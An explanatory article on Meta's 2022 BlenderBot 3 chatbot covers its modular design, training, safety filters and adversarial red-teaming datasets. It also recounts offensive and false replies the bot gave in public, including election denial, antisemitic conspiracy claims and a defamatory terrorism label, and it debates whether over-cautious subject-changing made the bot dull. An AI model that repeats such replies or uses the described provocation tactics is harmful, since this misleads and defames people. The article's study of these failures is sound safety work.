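# BlenderBot 3: Meta's 2022 public chatbot and how it learned from users, including hostile ones

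## What BlenderBot 3 was and how it produced a reply

BlenderBot 3 was a research chatbot that Meta, the company behind Facebook, opened to the public on 5 August 2022. Any adult in the United States could talk to it on a web page about almost anything. It searched the internet for material and kept notes on what a person had told it. Meta wanted to collect the conversations and people's feedback on the replies so that it could train better models and share the data with other researchers.

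Meta AI (2022), Meta's research division, argued that researchers cannot predict or simulate every conversation in a laboratory, so a chatbot has to talk with people "in the wild". Meta bought advertisements to attract visitors. Visitors had to be over 18, accept that the bot was for research and entertainment and might write untrue or offensive things, and agree not to deliberately provoke it into offensive statements. They could mark any message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and could choose whether Meta recorded their conversations for research.

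The model came in versions with 3 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. To run a copy with the published code, someone else needs only a file of their final values, called the "weights". ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*, the project page on Meta's software platform for dialogue research, offered the two smaller versions for download. Meta released the largest, which ran on the public web page, only by request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. Few others could have used it, because it needed 384 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors, compared with 56 for the middle version.

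### From Reddit threads to a chatbot

A language model is trained in two stages. In pre-training, a program feeds it an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. The pre-trained model can continue almost any piece of writing, polite or rude. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples that researchers have chosen, such as conversations in which one speaker listens well, so that the model's behaviour becomes more like them. For chatbots, many of these examples come from crowdworkers, whom researchers pay through an online marketplace to hold conversations or label messages.

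The first BlenderBot followed this recipe closely. For *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) pre-trained their models on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit. In each one, the model had to produce a comment given the preceding thread. They then fine-tuned the models on crowdworkers' conversations that mixed personality, knowledge and empathy. Their largest model had 9.4 billion parameters, and human judges found their best one more engaging than Google's chatbot Meena in 75% of head-to-head comparisons. Roller and colleagues added that fine-tuning on well-chosen conversations can also reduce the toxicity that a model picks up from large bodies of text.

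BlenderBot 2 followed in July 2021 with two features that its successor kept: it could search the internet, and it could save facts about the person it was talking to for use in later sessions. Facebook AI's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) illustrates the need for search with the American football player Tom Brady, who the earlier model said was still with the New England Patriots after he had changed teams. In Facebook AI's tests, search and memory cut the rate of invented facts from 9.1% to 3.0%. The system stored each person's notes separately so that nothing from one user's conversation appeared in another's. But the developers acknowledged that their models did not learn from their mistakes. If a user told BlenderBot 2 that a reply was wrong, the next user would still get the same reply.

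BlenderBot 3 was Meta's attempt to fill that gap. The versions with 30 billion and 175 billion parameters started from OPT, a family of language models that Meta had released earlier in 2022. Meta AI put the largest at about 58 times the size of BlenderBot 2, but ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0* gives 2.7 billion parameters for that system's larger version, so the true ratio is nearer 65. Meta had pre-trained OPT on the books, stories and news articles used for an earlier model called RoBERTa; parts of the Pile, a public collection that includes Wikipedia, film subtitles and web pages; and, once again, Reddit discussions. The fine-tuning data included the crowdworker conversations behind both earlier BlenderBots, sets of questions and answers, two collections of conversations about safety, and a new set of more than 20,000 conversations between people and bots.

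Before its public release, BlenderBot 3 had already trained on a large amount of text that strangers had written to each other online. Any account of what it learned from the public must first exclude what it learned from that text.

### Learning from users before 2022

One reason to collect conversations from the public is that a research budget limits how much conversation can be bought from crowdworkers. Another is that crowdworkers talk because the task pays, and may never raise the subjects, or use the tone, that people choose when they talk for their own reasons. If a model is trained only on paid conversations, its conversations with the public will differ from its training data.

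The best-known earlier attempt to let a chatbot learn from the public was Microsoft's Tay, a bot that talked like a 19-year-old American and launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Users sent Tay racist and sexist messages, it began posting racist and sexist messages too, and Microsoft took it down within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

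Microsoft's Tay became the standard warning about bots that learn from strangers, but it is weaker evidence of that danger than its fame suggests. Many of its worst tweets came from users who told it to repeat after them, which a bot can do without learning from users. Microsoft never made public whether this was a built-in function or something Tay had learned. Repetition does not explain other tweets, however. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that "it was made up". Without the system's internals, outsiders cannot tell how much of the damage came from training on users and how much from repetition. The same confusion arose with BlenderBot 3, but its internals are public, so the question can be answered.

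Researchers at Facebook meanwhile worked on a more controlled version of the idea. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that drew new training examples from its own conversations. After each user message, the system estimated how satisfied the user was with the conversation so far. If the estimate was above a threshold, it saved the message as an example of a good reply at that point. If the estimate was below the threshold, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said. It saved the answer as a second kind of example, used to train the model to predict the feedback a person would give. The researchers periodically retrained the model on everything it had gathered.

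The estimate of satisfaction came from a classifier, a model that sorts its input into categories instead of writing text. Classifiers do much of the work in BlenderBot 3's history, guarding the conversation and sorting the feedback, and researchers score them with three numbers that Hancock and colleagues' results illustrate well. They first tried a hand-written list of phrases that unhappy users tend to type. When the list flagged a user as dissatisfied, it was right 91% of the time; that share is its precision. But it caught only 27% of the users who really were dissatisfied, and that share is its recall. A rule that asked for feedback whenever the bot was unsure of its own reply had the opposite fault: it caught 99% of the cases by flagging nearly everything, with a precision of 39%. The F1 score combines the two numbers in a way that punishes a low value on either side:

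F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the list of phrases, this gives 2 × 0.91 × 0.27 / 1.18, or about 0.42. A plain average would have given a misleadingly high 0.59. A classifier the team trained on only 1,000 labelled examples reached 0.84 on all three measures.

The learning worked, within limits. The researchers tested whether the model could pick the real human reply out of 20 candidates. With 20,000 ordinary training examples, it did so 30.3% of the time, and adding 120,000 examples from the bot's own conversations raised that to 39.7%. With the full 131,000 ordinary examples, the gain was smaller, with accuracy rising from 44.7% to 46.3%. Training the model to imitate its own past replies reliably made it worse, even when those replies seemed to have pleased the user. The users in the study were crowdworkers. Some gave careless answers or misread the instructions,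 and the researchers kept those answers because they expected real deployments to be noisy too, but none of the crowdworkers had set out to make the bot misbehave.

The next experiment brought in volunteers. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) put their models into a free online game called LIGHT, set in a medieval fantasy world. A player took a role, such as a thief or a queen, and talked in character with another character whose lines came from a model. Each episode ran to six turns a side, after which the player could start another or quit. More than 13,000 people played. The team trained on the players' lines but not the model's, reasoning that an engaged human will say something sensible even in reply to nonsense. Over three rounds, they trained a first model on crowdworker data only, a second with about 51,000 added examples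 from players who had talked with the first, and a third with a further 180,000.

On the same kind of 20-candidate test, using conversations from the game, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 84.6% and then to 87.6%. Players also continued after an episode 1.3 percentage points more often with models trained on earlier players' lines than with models without that data, with an error margin of 0.7 points. Shuster and colleagues paid for advertisements but did not pay the players, so each line of dialogue cost about a fifth of what a crowdworker's line did. Each player's line also improved the model more, so reaching a given accuracy cost over eight times as much with crowdworker data as with player data.

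The difference in vocabulary explains why a line from a player was more useful for training than one from a crowdworker. In the same fantasy setting, players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers, "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "ur" 93 times as often. Crowdworkers talked more about peasants, crops and the harvest, so training on their dialogue did not prepare a model well for players who wanted a quest.

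LIGHT was the strongest evidence for what Meta did two years later, but it tested the approach under easier conditions than an open web page. Its bots chose their replies from a fixed stock of human-written lines that the team had screened for offensive language, so the worst they could produce was an inoffensive line that didn't fit the conversation. The game also gave players stars for good acting and ranked them on a leaderboard, both of which rewarded the behaviour the researchers wanted to train on. BlenderBot 3 composed its own replies, spoke as itself instead of as a character, and had no comparable way to make sincere conversation the more enjoyable choice for users.

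### When the model learned, and when it did not

Both of these experiments retrained their models between rounds and never during a conversation. BlenderBot 3 worked the same way. According to a footnote in their technical description of the system, Meta's researchers did not update the model online and would instead train it on successive large batches of collected data.

BlenderBot 3's weights stayed the same while people talked to it. Meta stored their messages in a database until someone decided whether to train on them. If two hundred people had spent the first Saturday telling the bot that the moon is hollow, a newcomer on Sunday would have talked to a model with exactly the same weights as on Friday. Readers of Meta AI's announcement could fairly have expected the bot to learn immediately, because it said that the more people interact with the model, "the more it learns from its experiences".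 Microsoft had promised something similar of Tay. Meta's researchers did eventually train on such data. ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* reports that the resulting model, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

Other people's messages therefore could not have shaped what the bot wrote in its first days. It drew on its pre-training and fine-tuning, the web pages it fetched, and its exchanges with the current user, including any notes it had kept. Using web pages and past exchanges was not learning, as the way it put a reply together shows, though it could look like learning because the bot might repeat something the user had told it the day before.

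### One turn, step by step

BlenderBot 3 produced a reply by running a sequence of modules. Each had a small job and output a short piece of text, which later modules used as input. All the modules that wrote text were the same language model. A special marker in the input indicated which job to do, and the model had been fine-tuned on examples of each. Some of these examples came from BlenderBot 2's data. In one dataset, crowdworkers searched the web while they chatted, which provided examples of search queries and of replies that used the results. In another, pairs of people chatted over several sessions, which provided examples of what to remember.

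In a hypothetical conversation, a woman tells BlenderBot 3 that her apartment gets sun only in the morning. A week later, she says she wants to grow tomatoes on her balcony and asks which kind to buy.

1. The first module reads her message and outputs one of two fixed phrases, for searching or for not searching. A question about tomato varieties calls for facts, so here it chooses to search. Had she written only that she was tired, it would probably have chosen not to.
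2. The next module reads the conversation and writes a search query: "best tomato varieties for balcony pots".
3. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, sends the query to Mojeek, a British search engine, and gets back a handful of documents.
4. The knowledge module reads the documents together with the conversation and produces one short passage worth using: "Tiny Tim is a dwarf tomato that grows about a foot tall and suits small pots."
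5. A separate decision concerns long-term memory. The model outputs whether its notes on this user would help, and if so it picks one out: "My apartment only gets sun in the morning."
6. The reply module now has the conversation, the sentence about Tiny Tim and the note about the sun, each with its own label. It writes: "You could try Tiny Tim, which stays about a foot tall. Since you only get morning sun, I'd keep it right up against the railing."
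7. A last module condenses her message into a new note for another day, "I want to grow tomatoes on my balcony." For a message that reveals nothing about the person, it outputs a phrase meaning that there is nothing to keep.

When a turn needed neither the web nor the notes, the model picked a topic from the conversation, here perhaps "tomatoes", and the reply module used it to stay on the subject. Separate safety checks screened the finished reply before the user saw it.

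None of these steps changes the model's parameters. The note about the morning sun is stored as text, which the model reads as it does the rest of the conversation. Deleting the note would remove that information, but what the model learned from Reddit in pre-training can't be removed this way. If the woman had instead said that tomatoes are a government plot, the bot might well have agreed, and might have brought the plot up again the following week from its notes. That would have been a failure, but it would not have carried over into the bot's conversations with other people.

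Dividing the process into steps was useful because Meta's web page let users open a message and see the search results or memories behind it, so they could often tell whether a mistake came from a bad source or from misusing a good one. The steps also created new ways to fail. In step 4 the model took its sentence from whatever Mojeek had returned, and if the page was a joke or a conspiracy site, the reply module received that sentence with the same label as a sound one. If the model wrongly chose not to search in step 1, the reply module could draw only on the conversation and its training, and OPT's training text stopped before the events that people were likely to ask about. Web search was the only way that something a stranger wrote in the morning could appear in a reply that afternoon without any further training.

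### How good the replies were

BlenderBot 3 did fairly well by the standards of 2022. Crowdworkers who chatted with it gave it an average overall rating of 4.45 out of 5, compared with 4.11 for BlenderBot 2. Meta AI announced a 31% improvement in overall rating on conversational tasks, but 4.45 is only about 8% higher than 4.11, so the 31% figure presumably comes from a different comparison. Meta AI also reported that judges found BlenderBot 3 knowledgeable twice as often as BlenderBot 2, and factually wrong 47% less often.

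A second test compared BlenderBot 3 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, on questions about recent topics. Judges found BlenderBot 3 more up to date in 82% of comparisons and more specific in 76%. The first result was almost inevitable, because BlenderBot 3 had a search engine and InstructGPT did not. But judges thought InstructGPT's reply made more sense in 57% of comparisons, against 43% for BlenderBot 3. A current fact in step 4 did not guarantee that step 6 would use it sensibly, and Meta AI described the bot as still occasionally incorrect, inconsistent and off-topic. These results date from a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and the assistants of 2026 are far more capable than either system.

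## The safety checks between the model and the user

Software outside the language model checked the user's message, then checked the reply module's draft before it reached the screen. ParlAI's technical report describes the order. Suppose a man writes that people from a neighbouring country are all thieves, and asks whether BlenderBot 3 agrees. A safety classifier and a list of keywords screen his message. If either flags it, he gets a canned reply that changes the subject. If neither does, the model drafts an answer, and the same classifier and list screen the draft. He sees the draft if it passes, and a change of subject if it doesn't.

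Meta's researchers screened users' messages to keep the bot out of conversations it was likely to handle badly. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, had found that when people tried to provoke bots, the bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages. The bots also replied offensively to 12.9% of messages that were harmless in themselves, so checking only users' messages would not have been enough.

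The researchers call the canned change of subject a non sequitur. In Xu and colleagues' version, which BlenderBot 3 followed closely, it begins "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and proposes a topic drawn at random from 1,087 that the team had judged safe. One tester who wrote about stealing people's things in the park was invited to discuss Cheetos. Another, who had mocked old people, was offered the singer Gary Numan as a topic. The canned reply becomes part of the conversation, so the model can carry on if the tester takes up the new topic. Xu and colleagues also tried a blander reply, in which the bot apologised for not knowing what to say. Judges significantly preferred the ordinary BlenderBot to a model trained to give that reply, while a model trained to give non sequiturs did about as well as the original.

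According to the technical report, a few subjects had their own checks, including intent to self-harm and medical issues such as covid, and Meta wrote specific messages for them. Changing the subject would be a terrible response to someone who had just mentioned suicide. With medical advice, a polite sentence can contain a dangerous mistake that a classifier trained on offensive language is unlikely to flag. When Xu and colleagues ran one of their safety classifiers on crowdworkers' conversations about politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex or relationships, it flagged only 9.6% of the messages.

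### What the classifier learned from

The classifier labels a message safe or unsafe based on the conversation before it. "That sounds like a lot of fun" is a fine reply to someone planning a picnic, but the first BlenderBot wrote it to the tester who stole things in the park. For the conversational part of the training data, crowdworkers marked a message as unsafe if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online, a standard that covers much more than abuse. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) report that an earlier classifier built to the same standard flagged a bot for writing that it preferred whiskey to wine. They suspected the reason was that the bot had mentioned alcohol to a stranger, who might be under age.

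Meta trained the launch classifier on three collections. The oldest, Wikipedia Toxic Comments, holds about 150,000 comments collected to identify personal attacks. A classifier trained on such comments learns to spot plain insults but misses subtler ones, and people trying to evade it soon find the gaps. The second collection, Build-it Break-it Fix-it, was an attempt to close those gaps in advance. Crowdworkers wrote offensive messages that an existing classifier would wrongly label harmless, the researchers retrained the classifier on them, and the crowdworkers tried again. This produced 16,000 examples, all written by people.

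Xu and colleagues built the third collection, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, by applying the same idea to whole conversations. They asked crowdworkers to chat with a bot over 14 turns, try to provoke an unsafe reply, and label each reply as it came. Three other people then checked the labels. The collection has 5,784 conversations with almost 79,000 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and bots wrote a third of those. At first many crowdworkers swore at the bot, which taught the researchers little because existing classifiers already caught swearing. New instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects instead. The crowdworkers' own messages then became less offensive and the bots' replies more so. Crowdworkers also got better at provoking unsafe replies with practice, both across conversations and within a single one, as they discovered what worked on a particular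 bot.

Training on these examples of people attacking a bot improved the classifier greatly, and letting it see the preceding conversation helped a little more. On held-out conversations of the same kind, a version trained without the new data had an F1 score of 60.7 out of 100 for unsafe messages. Adding the data raised the score to 78.3 when the classifier saw only one message at a time, and to 80.8 when it also saw the preceding conversation.

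Dinan and colleagues tested a keyword list comparable to BlenderBot 3's on 500 messages from the same collection. When the list flagged a message, it was right 94% of the time, but it caught only 7% of the unsafe messages. Xu and colleagues tried preventing BlenderBot from using listed words. On Reddit threads, the share of its replies that a classifier flagged fell only from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another, because most offensive things can be said in ordinary words. A list like this takes little computation and raises few false alarms, but the classifier still has to catch nearly all the unsafe messages.

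### Why the classifier stood outside the model

BlenderBot 2 had used another approach, which Xu and colleagues called baked-in safety. The researchers run a safety classifier over the training conversations. Wherever it flags the last message or the reply the model is meant to learn, they replace that reply with a non sequitur. The model then learns to change the subject when a conversation turns nasty, so it needs no classifier after training.

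A chatbot with safety built into the model needs less computing power than one with a separate classifier, and is easier to share. Built-in safety also protects people who use someone else's copy, since anyone who downloads a chatbot can leave out a separate classifier. That mattered for BlenderBot 3 because Meta offered its two smaller versions for download. But Meta's researchers chose a separate classifier because their earlier tests had found it safer and no less engaging.

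Xu and colleagues ran those tests on the 2.7-billion-parameter version of the first BlenderBot. They added various protections and had each variant continue 180 hostile conversations. Three people judged whether each reply was acceptable. In a separate test, crowdworkers had ordinary conversations with the bots. Judges then compared pairs of these conversations and chose the speaker they would rather talk to at length. The last two columns of the table come from the ordinary conversations.

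| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies under attack | Judges preferring it to the unprotected version | Replies that were non sequiturs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 55.0% | – | – |
| Baked-in safety | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| The same classifier used as an outside filter | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Outside filter also trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Filter for sensitive topics only | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
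| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue filter and topic filter together | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

The second and third rows are the relevant comparison for Meta's choice because both versions used the same classifier. Using it to prepare the training data gave 75.6% acceptable replies, while running it during the conversation gave 87.2%. The further rise to 94.4% came from better data for the classifier, and Xu and colleagues did not test a baked-in model with the same data. Of these protections, only the topic filter used alone made people like the bot significantly less. In the other rows, the differences from an even split are small enough to be due to chance.

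The 94.4% probably overstates the classifier's performance, however. The 180 test conversations came from the same exercise as its new training data, so the attacks were similar to those it had trained on. The testers were also talking to six earlier versions of the bot, none of which had the new filter, so nobody had yet spent 14 turns looking for that filter's weak spots. Xu and colleagues did not claim to have solved the problem. Even their safest combination failed on 3.4% of the test, and they asked whether that was good enough for deployment. When one tester asked the bot for its least favourite country, the new filter allowed a reply saying that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

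The choice was not permanent, and Meta's researchers later went back to the baked-in method when they retrained the bot.

### Teaching the model to apologise

Some offensive replies were bound to get through, so Meta also trained the model to respond when someone objects to one. Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) studied how chatbots handle such objections in *SaFeRDialogues*. The chatbots mostly ignored the objection or defended the remark. In one conversation, someone objected that it was sexist to say women belong in the kitchen, and the first BlenderBot replied that it was biological. Ung and colleagues traced this behaviour to the models' training text, since people who are criticised on Reddit tend to defend themselves.

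The researchers began with 7,049 excerpts from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, each ending in an unsafe message. One group of crowdworkers wrote an objection to that message. Another group then answered the objection politely, accepting the criticism and steering the conversation somewhere friendlier. After a quality check, 7,881 complete examples remained. Once fine-tuned on them, the first BlenderBot apologized in response to about 90% of objections, up from 19.2%. In 83% of comparisons, judges thought the retrained model's reply was more likely to lead to a civil conversation than the original's.

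The retrained model's apologies were rather mechanical. Five sentences made up 85% of its answers to objections, and it could also apologise for things it had not done. When it mentioned that women in the United States could not vote until 1920, and the other person exclaimed that this was sexist, it said sorry and promised to reflect. Ung and colleagues pointed out that the apology changes nothing in the model, which would go on making the same offensive remark to other people. A user of BlenderBot 3 who received such an apology could easily have believed that the bot had just learned something.

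BlenderBot 3's fine-tuning included about 6,000 of these examples, among about 745,000 examples of replies that used neither search results nor notes. ParlAI's researchers checked the effect with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means that predicting each next word fragment is, on average, about as hard as picking from six equally likely options. On the SaFeRDialogues conversations, the largest BlenderBot 3 had a perplexity of 6.2, while OPT, the model it was built from, had 10.7 even when given a few sample conversations. The fine-tuned model had therefore moved towards this kind of reply, though perplexity doesn't measure how often it would apologise in practice.

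The outside filter could also keep the model from apologizing as it had been trained to. Ung and colleagues tested the first BlenderBot with a safety filter in front of it, and it ignored objections more often than any other system they compared. The filter reacted to the unpleasant conversation and changed the subject before the model could respond. BlenderBot 3 had both the apology training and a filter, so if a user's objection set off the filter, the chatbot would have changed the subject when the model might have apologized.

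### The model without its filters

ParlAI's researchers also tested the models with every filter switched off, using Safety Bench, a set of automatic tests that Dinan and colleagues had published the year before. Its first part gives the model 180 prompts in each of four settings: friendly chat between crowdworkers, ordinary posts from Twitter, openly offensive messages, and the 180 hostile conversations from Xu and colleagues' test. Three tools then check each reply: a word list, a safety classifier, and Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. The table shows the share of replies that at least one tool flagged.

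| Model | Friendly chat | Twitter posts | Offensive messages | Hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 2.8% | 15.6% | 26.1% | 16.1% |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion parameters | 5.0% | 13.3% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| OPT, no examples | 5.0% | 12.8% | 38.9% | 22.2% |
| OPT, a few examples | 6.7% | 13.9% | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion parameters | 1.1% | 4.4% | 21.7% | 27.8% |

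The largest BlenderBot 3 had the fewest flagged replies in the first three settings, by a wide margin on Twitter posts. In the hostile conversations it came fourth out of five, with 50 of 180 replies flagged, compared with 29 for BlenderBot 1. One possible reason is that the hostile conversations rely on hints and leading questions, whereas the offensive messages are blunt. Dinan and colleagues had noticed that some models did better on the hostile conversations than on the blunt messages, and suggested that these models might not have understood the hints. BlenderBot 1 fits that pattern, while the largest BlenderBot 3 did worse on the hostile conversations, as one would expect if it understood the hints and went along with them.

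The second part of Safety Bench tests whether a model agrees with insults. It uses 510 hateful prompts built from a template that attaches an insulting adjective to a group of people, such as "Women are unintelligent". According to the technical report, a safety classifier flagged 42.6% of replies from the largest BlenderBot 3 model, compared with 6.5% of BlenderBot 1's.

That second figure looks wrong. When Dinan and colleagues gave the same test to the first BlenderBot in 2021, the classifier flagged 24.7% of its replies, and 6.3% of its replies contained no negation, such as "not" or "don't". The 2022 results for BlenderBot 1 list nearly the same numbers with the labels swapped: 6.5% flagged and 25.3% without a negation. If the 2022 labels are the wrong way round, the classifier flagged 40.8% of BlenderBot 3's replies and 25.3% of BlenderBot 1's. That gap is much smaller, but BlenderBot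 1 still does better. Its phrasing may explain part of the difference, since in 2021 most of its answers to these prompts began with "I don't think".

The results for hostile conversations also need caution. In 2021 Dinan and colleagues found that 23.3% of the first BlenderBot's replies in these conversations were flagged, compared with 16.1% in the 2022 results. Measured against the 2021 figure, the largest BlenderBot 3 had only eight more flagged replies. The tools are also crude. All three flagged the same reply in just 2.8% of BlenderBot 3's replies here, and when Dinan and colleagues checked the classifier they used for the first part of the test, it missed about half of the messages that people had labelled unsafe.

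ParlAI's researchers found the safety of the largest model "to largely outperform" that of the smaller BlenderBot 3, OPT and the first BlenderBot. This is a fair description of how it behaved with polite people and even with merely rude ones, but not of the hostile conversations, an exception the researchers noted, or the hateful prompts, where BlenderBot 1 did better on two of the three measures. Those two tests are the closest to what a public chatbot could expect from people who wanted to embarrass its maker, and the largest model showed no clear improvement on them over BlenderBot 1, which dates from 2020.

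Blocking offensive replies therefore depended on the filters. If a quarter of the model's drafts to hostile users were offensive and the filters stopped nine out of ten of them, about one reply in 40 would still be offensive. At that rate, every thousand hostile messages would produce about 25 offensive replies, and some did appear in public within days. ParlAI's researchers had found such failures themselves, and the appendix to their report includes two conversations between a researcher and the largest BlenderBot 3 that got past the filters. In one, about virtual reality, the bot gives an answer that could offend the other person. The other is an unsafe conversation about kidney transplants, the kind of medical subject the special checks were supposed to handle.

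### The cost of changing the subject

A filter can also replace a good answer by mistake. If someone asks a sincere question and the bot suddenly offers to talk about Piccadilly Circus, it seems to have stopped following the conversation. The user can't tell whether the model wrote something irrelevant or a filter replaced its answer. When users gave a thumbs-down, Meta let them choose a reason, and one option was that the bot was off topic or ignoring them, which would describe either case.

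How much changing the subject spoils a conversation depends on how often it happens. In Xu and colleagues' ordinary conversations, the filter trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue changed the subject in 0.3% of replies, and people did not mind, but crowdworkers making small talk rarely trigger a filter. The topic filter, which avoided politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex or relationships, changed the subject in 8.0% of replies, and judges preferred the unprotected bot by 63% to 37%. That preference disappeared when the researchers combined the topic filter with a safety filter, and they could not explain why. Ung and colleagues found a clearer drawback when a person had just objected to an offensive remark. Judges found an apology more engaging than the filtered bot's reply by 65% to 35%.

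Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed caution for the bot's poor reception. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT to enormous public interest, he told a forum that BlenderBot had been boring "because it was made safe". *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes the remark and reports his complaint that Meta had been "overly careful about content moderation". For example, the bot would change the subject if a user asked about religion. According to the article, ChatGPT would discuss the idea of falsehoods in the Quran or write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress.

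The example fits the experiments quite well. Religion was on Xu and colleagues' list of topics to avoid, and the filter for those topics, when used on its own, clearly made people like the bot less. ParlAI's technical report does not list religion among BlenderBot 3's special checks, but it gives self-harm and medical issues only as examples. But LeCun's remark leaves out a good deal as a general explanation. Fortune (2023) wrote that same month that the bot had brought Meta "a barrage of bad press" for replies that were sometimes incoherent, offensive or conspiracy-minded, and none of those faults comes from too much safety. The model also wrote the replies that passed the filters, and in the comparison on recent topics, judges had already found InstructGPT's answers more sensible than BlenderBot 3's. A version with looser filters might therefore still have struck people as dull beside ChatGPT.

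## What the bot said in public and where the offensive replies came from

Meta opened BlenderBot 3's web page on Friday, 5 August 2022, and people began posting the bot's odd replies the same day. The data scientist Max Woolf wrote on Twitter, also that day, that the chatbot had "opinions" about Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg.

Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, turned such posts into a news story that Sunday, 7 August. In a string of tweets with screenshots, Horwitz (2022) called BlenderBot 3 a "Facebook-hating, election denying chatbot". In one exchange, the bot wrote that Donald Trump was still president and always would be. *Meta’s new AI chatbot thinks Trump is still US president* (Silicon Republic, 2022) reports that, when asked about this, the bot replied that it meant "even after his second term ends in 2024". In another exchange, which *Meta’s Artificial Intelligence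 Chatbot Spews ‘Unacceptable’ Antisemitic Conspiracy Theory* (Ghermezian, 2022) dates to the same Sunday, the bot said it was "not implausible" that Jewish people control the economy. It also praised Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, as the world's greatest president, and claimed to be a plumber.

By Monday the business press was covering the story. Bloomberg News' *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) opened with Horwitz's exchanges and added some of its own, in which the bot approved of Joe Biden in one conversation and supported Bernie Sanders in another. Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, credited both Horwitz and Business Insider with finding the stereotypes about Jews. The bot had also told Insider's reporters that Trump was the current president, that Biden had run in 2020 "but lost", and that Zuckerberg was "too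 creepy and manipulative", an insult that many later articles repeated. It told Vice that its life had been much better since it deleted Facebook.

Reporters kept testing the bot all week. Thorbecke's CNN article, *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* (2022), reports that the bot wrote that it was alive and human, and that there was "definitely a lot of evidence" of a stolen election. On Tuesday, Cramer, the editor of the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, spent an hour trying to bait it into talking about Jews, but it mostly responded with invitations to its synagogue. It gave a colleague of Cramer's a conspiracy theory about the Rothschilds and the attacks of 11 September. JNS's *Anti-Semitic robots?* (2022) recounts that on Thursday 11 August the bot asked a reporter for that Jewish news service what he was reading. When he said it was about the Holocaust, the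 bot asked whether he knew that many people think it was a hoax.

The most damaging reply came later, when Jen King of Stanford University asked the bot "Who is a terrorist?" It replied that this depends on whom you ask, but that some governments and two international organisations considered Maria Renske Schaake to be one. Marietje Schaake, as she is known, is a former Dutch member of the European Parliament and King's colleague at Stanford. She could think of no group that would call her a terrorist. The AI Incident Database's *Marietje Schaake* page dates the incident to 25 August 2022. The Daily Dot's *‘AI cannot be an excuse’* describes an attempt to repeat the exchange, in which the bot declined to answer. Meta did not dispute the original exchange, and said in a statement for The New York Times' *What Can You Do When A.I. Lies About You?* (2023) that the model had combined two unrelated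 pieces of information into one incorrect sentence.

### Why other users could not have taught it

In many early articles, journalists assumed that the bot had picked up these views from the people talking to it. PopSci put that explanation in its title, *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation*. Bloomberg News defined chatbots as software that learns from its interactions with the public. After seeing contradictory replies about Trump, Horwitz guessed that people had "pounded" the bot with messages from both sides. The mistake was easy to make because Meta had called the bot "An AI Chatbot That Improves Through Conversation" in the title of its launch announcement.

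Meta retrained its models in batches, so the improvement was supposed to come later. ParlAI did not publish its report on the retrained model, BlenderBot 3x, until June 2023. In August 2022, the model could not pass on what one person typed to another person.

The replies also don't fit well with the idea that the public had trained the bot. Woolf was already posting about its opinions of Zuckerberg on the day it opened. If users had taught it to dislike him, it should have disliked him fairly consistently. In *You can turn Meta's chatbot against Mark Zuckerberg*, Robertson opened two browser sessions, and the bot described Zuckerberg as unethical in one and as a respected philanthropist in the other. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's new AI chatbot will not stop owning Mark Zuckerberg* reports that the bot called him "creepy and manipulative" to an Insider reporter, but "a great guy" when the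 same reporter worded the question slightly differently. A model trained on both admiring and hostile posts can produce either kind of reply, depending on the wording of the question and on what came before it.

The bot did seem to have learned something when Cramer went back on Thursday, asked some of the same questions and got much blander answers. It now said Biden was president, although it added that Trump would be back soon. Cramer could not tell whether the bot had learned from conversation or Meta had intervened. Intervention is much more likely, since Meta could adjust its filters without retraining anything. But on the same day the bot told JNS that Trump was president and brought up Holocaust denial, so the blander answers Cramer got may have been partly luck.

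### Old text

Several of the false claims were out of date. The bot said Trump was still president, but he had left office in January 2021. It told Bloomberg that the Texas politician Beto O'Rourke was running for president, which he did in 2019; by August 2022 he was running for governor. Horwitz noticed that it kept bringing up Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. It also wrote that Zuckerberg "is testifying", though he had testified to Congress about the affair in April 2018.

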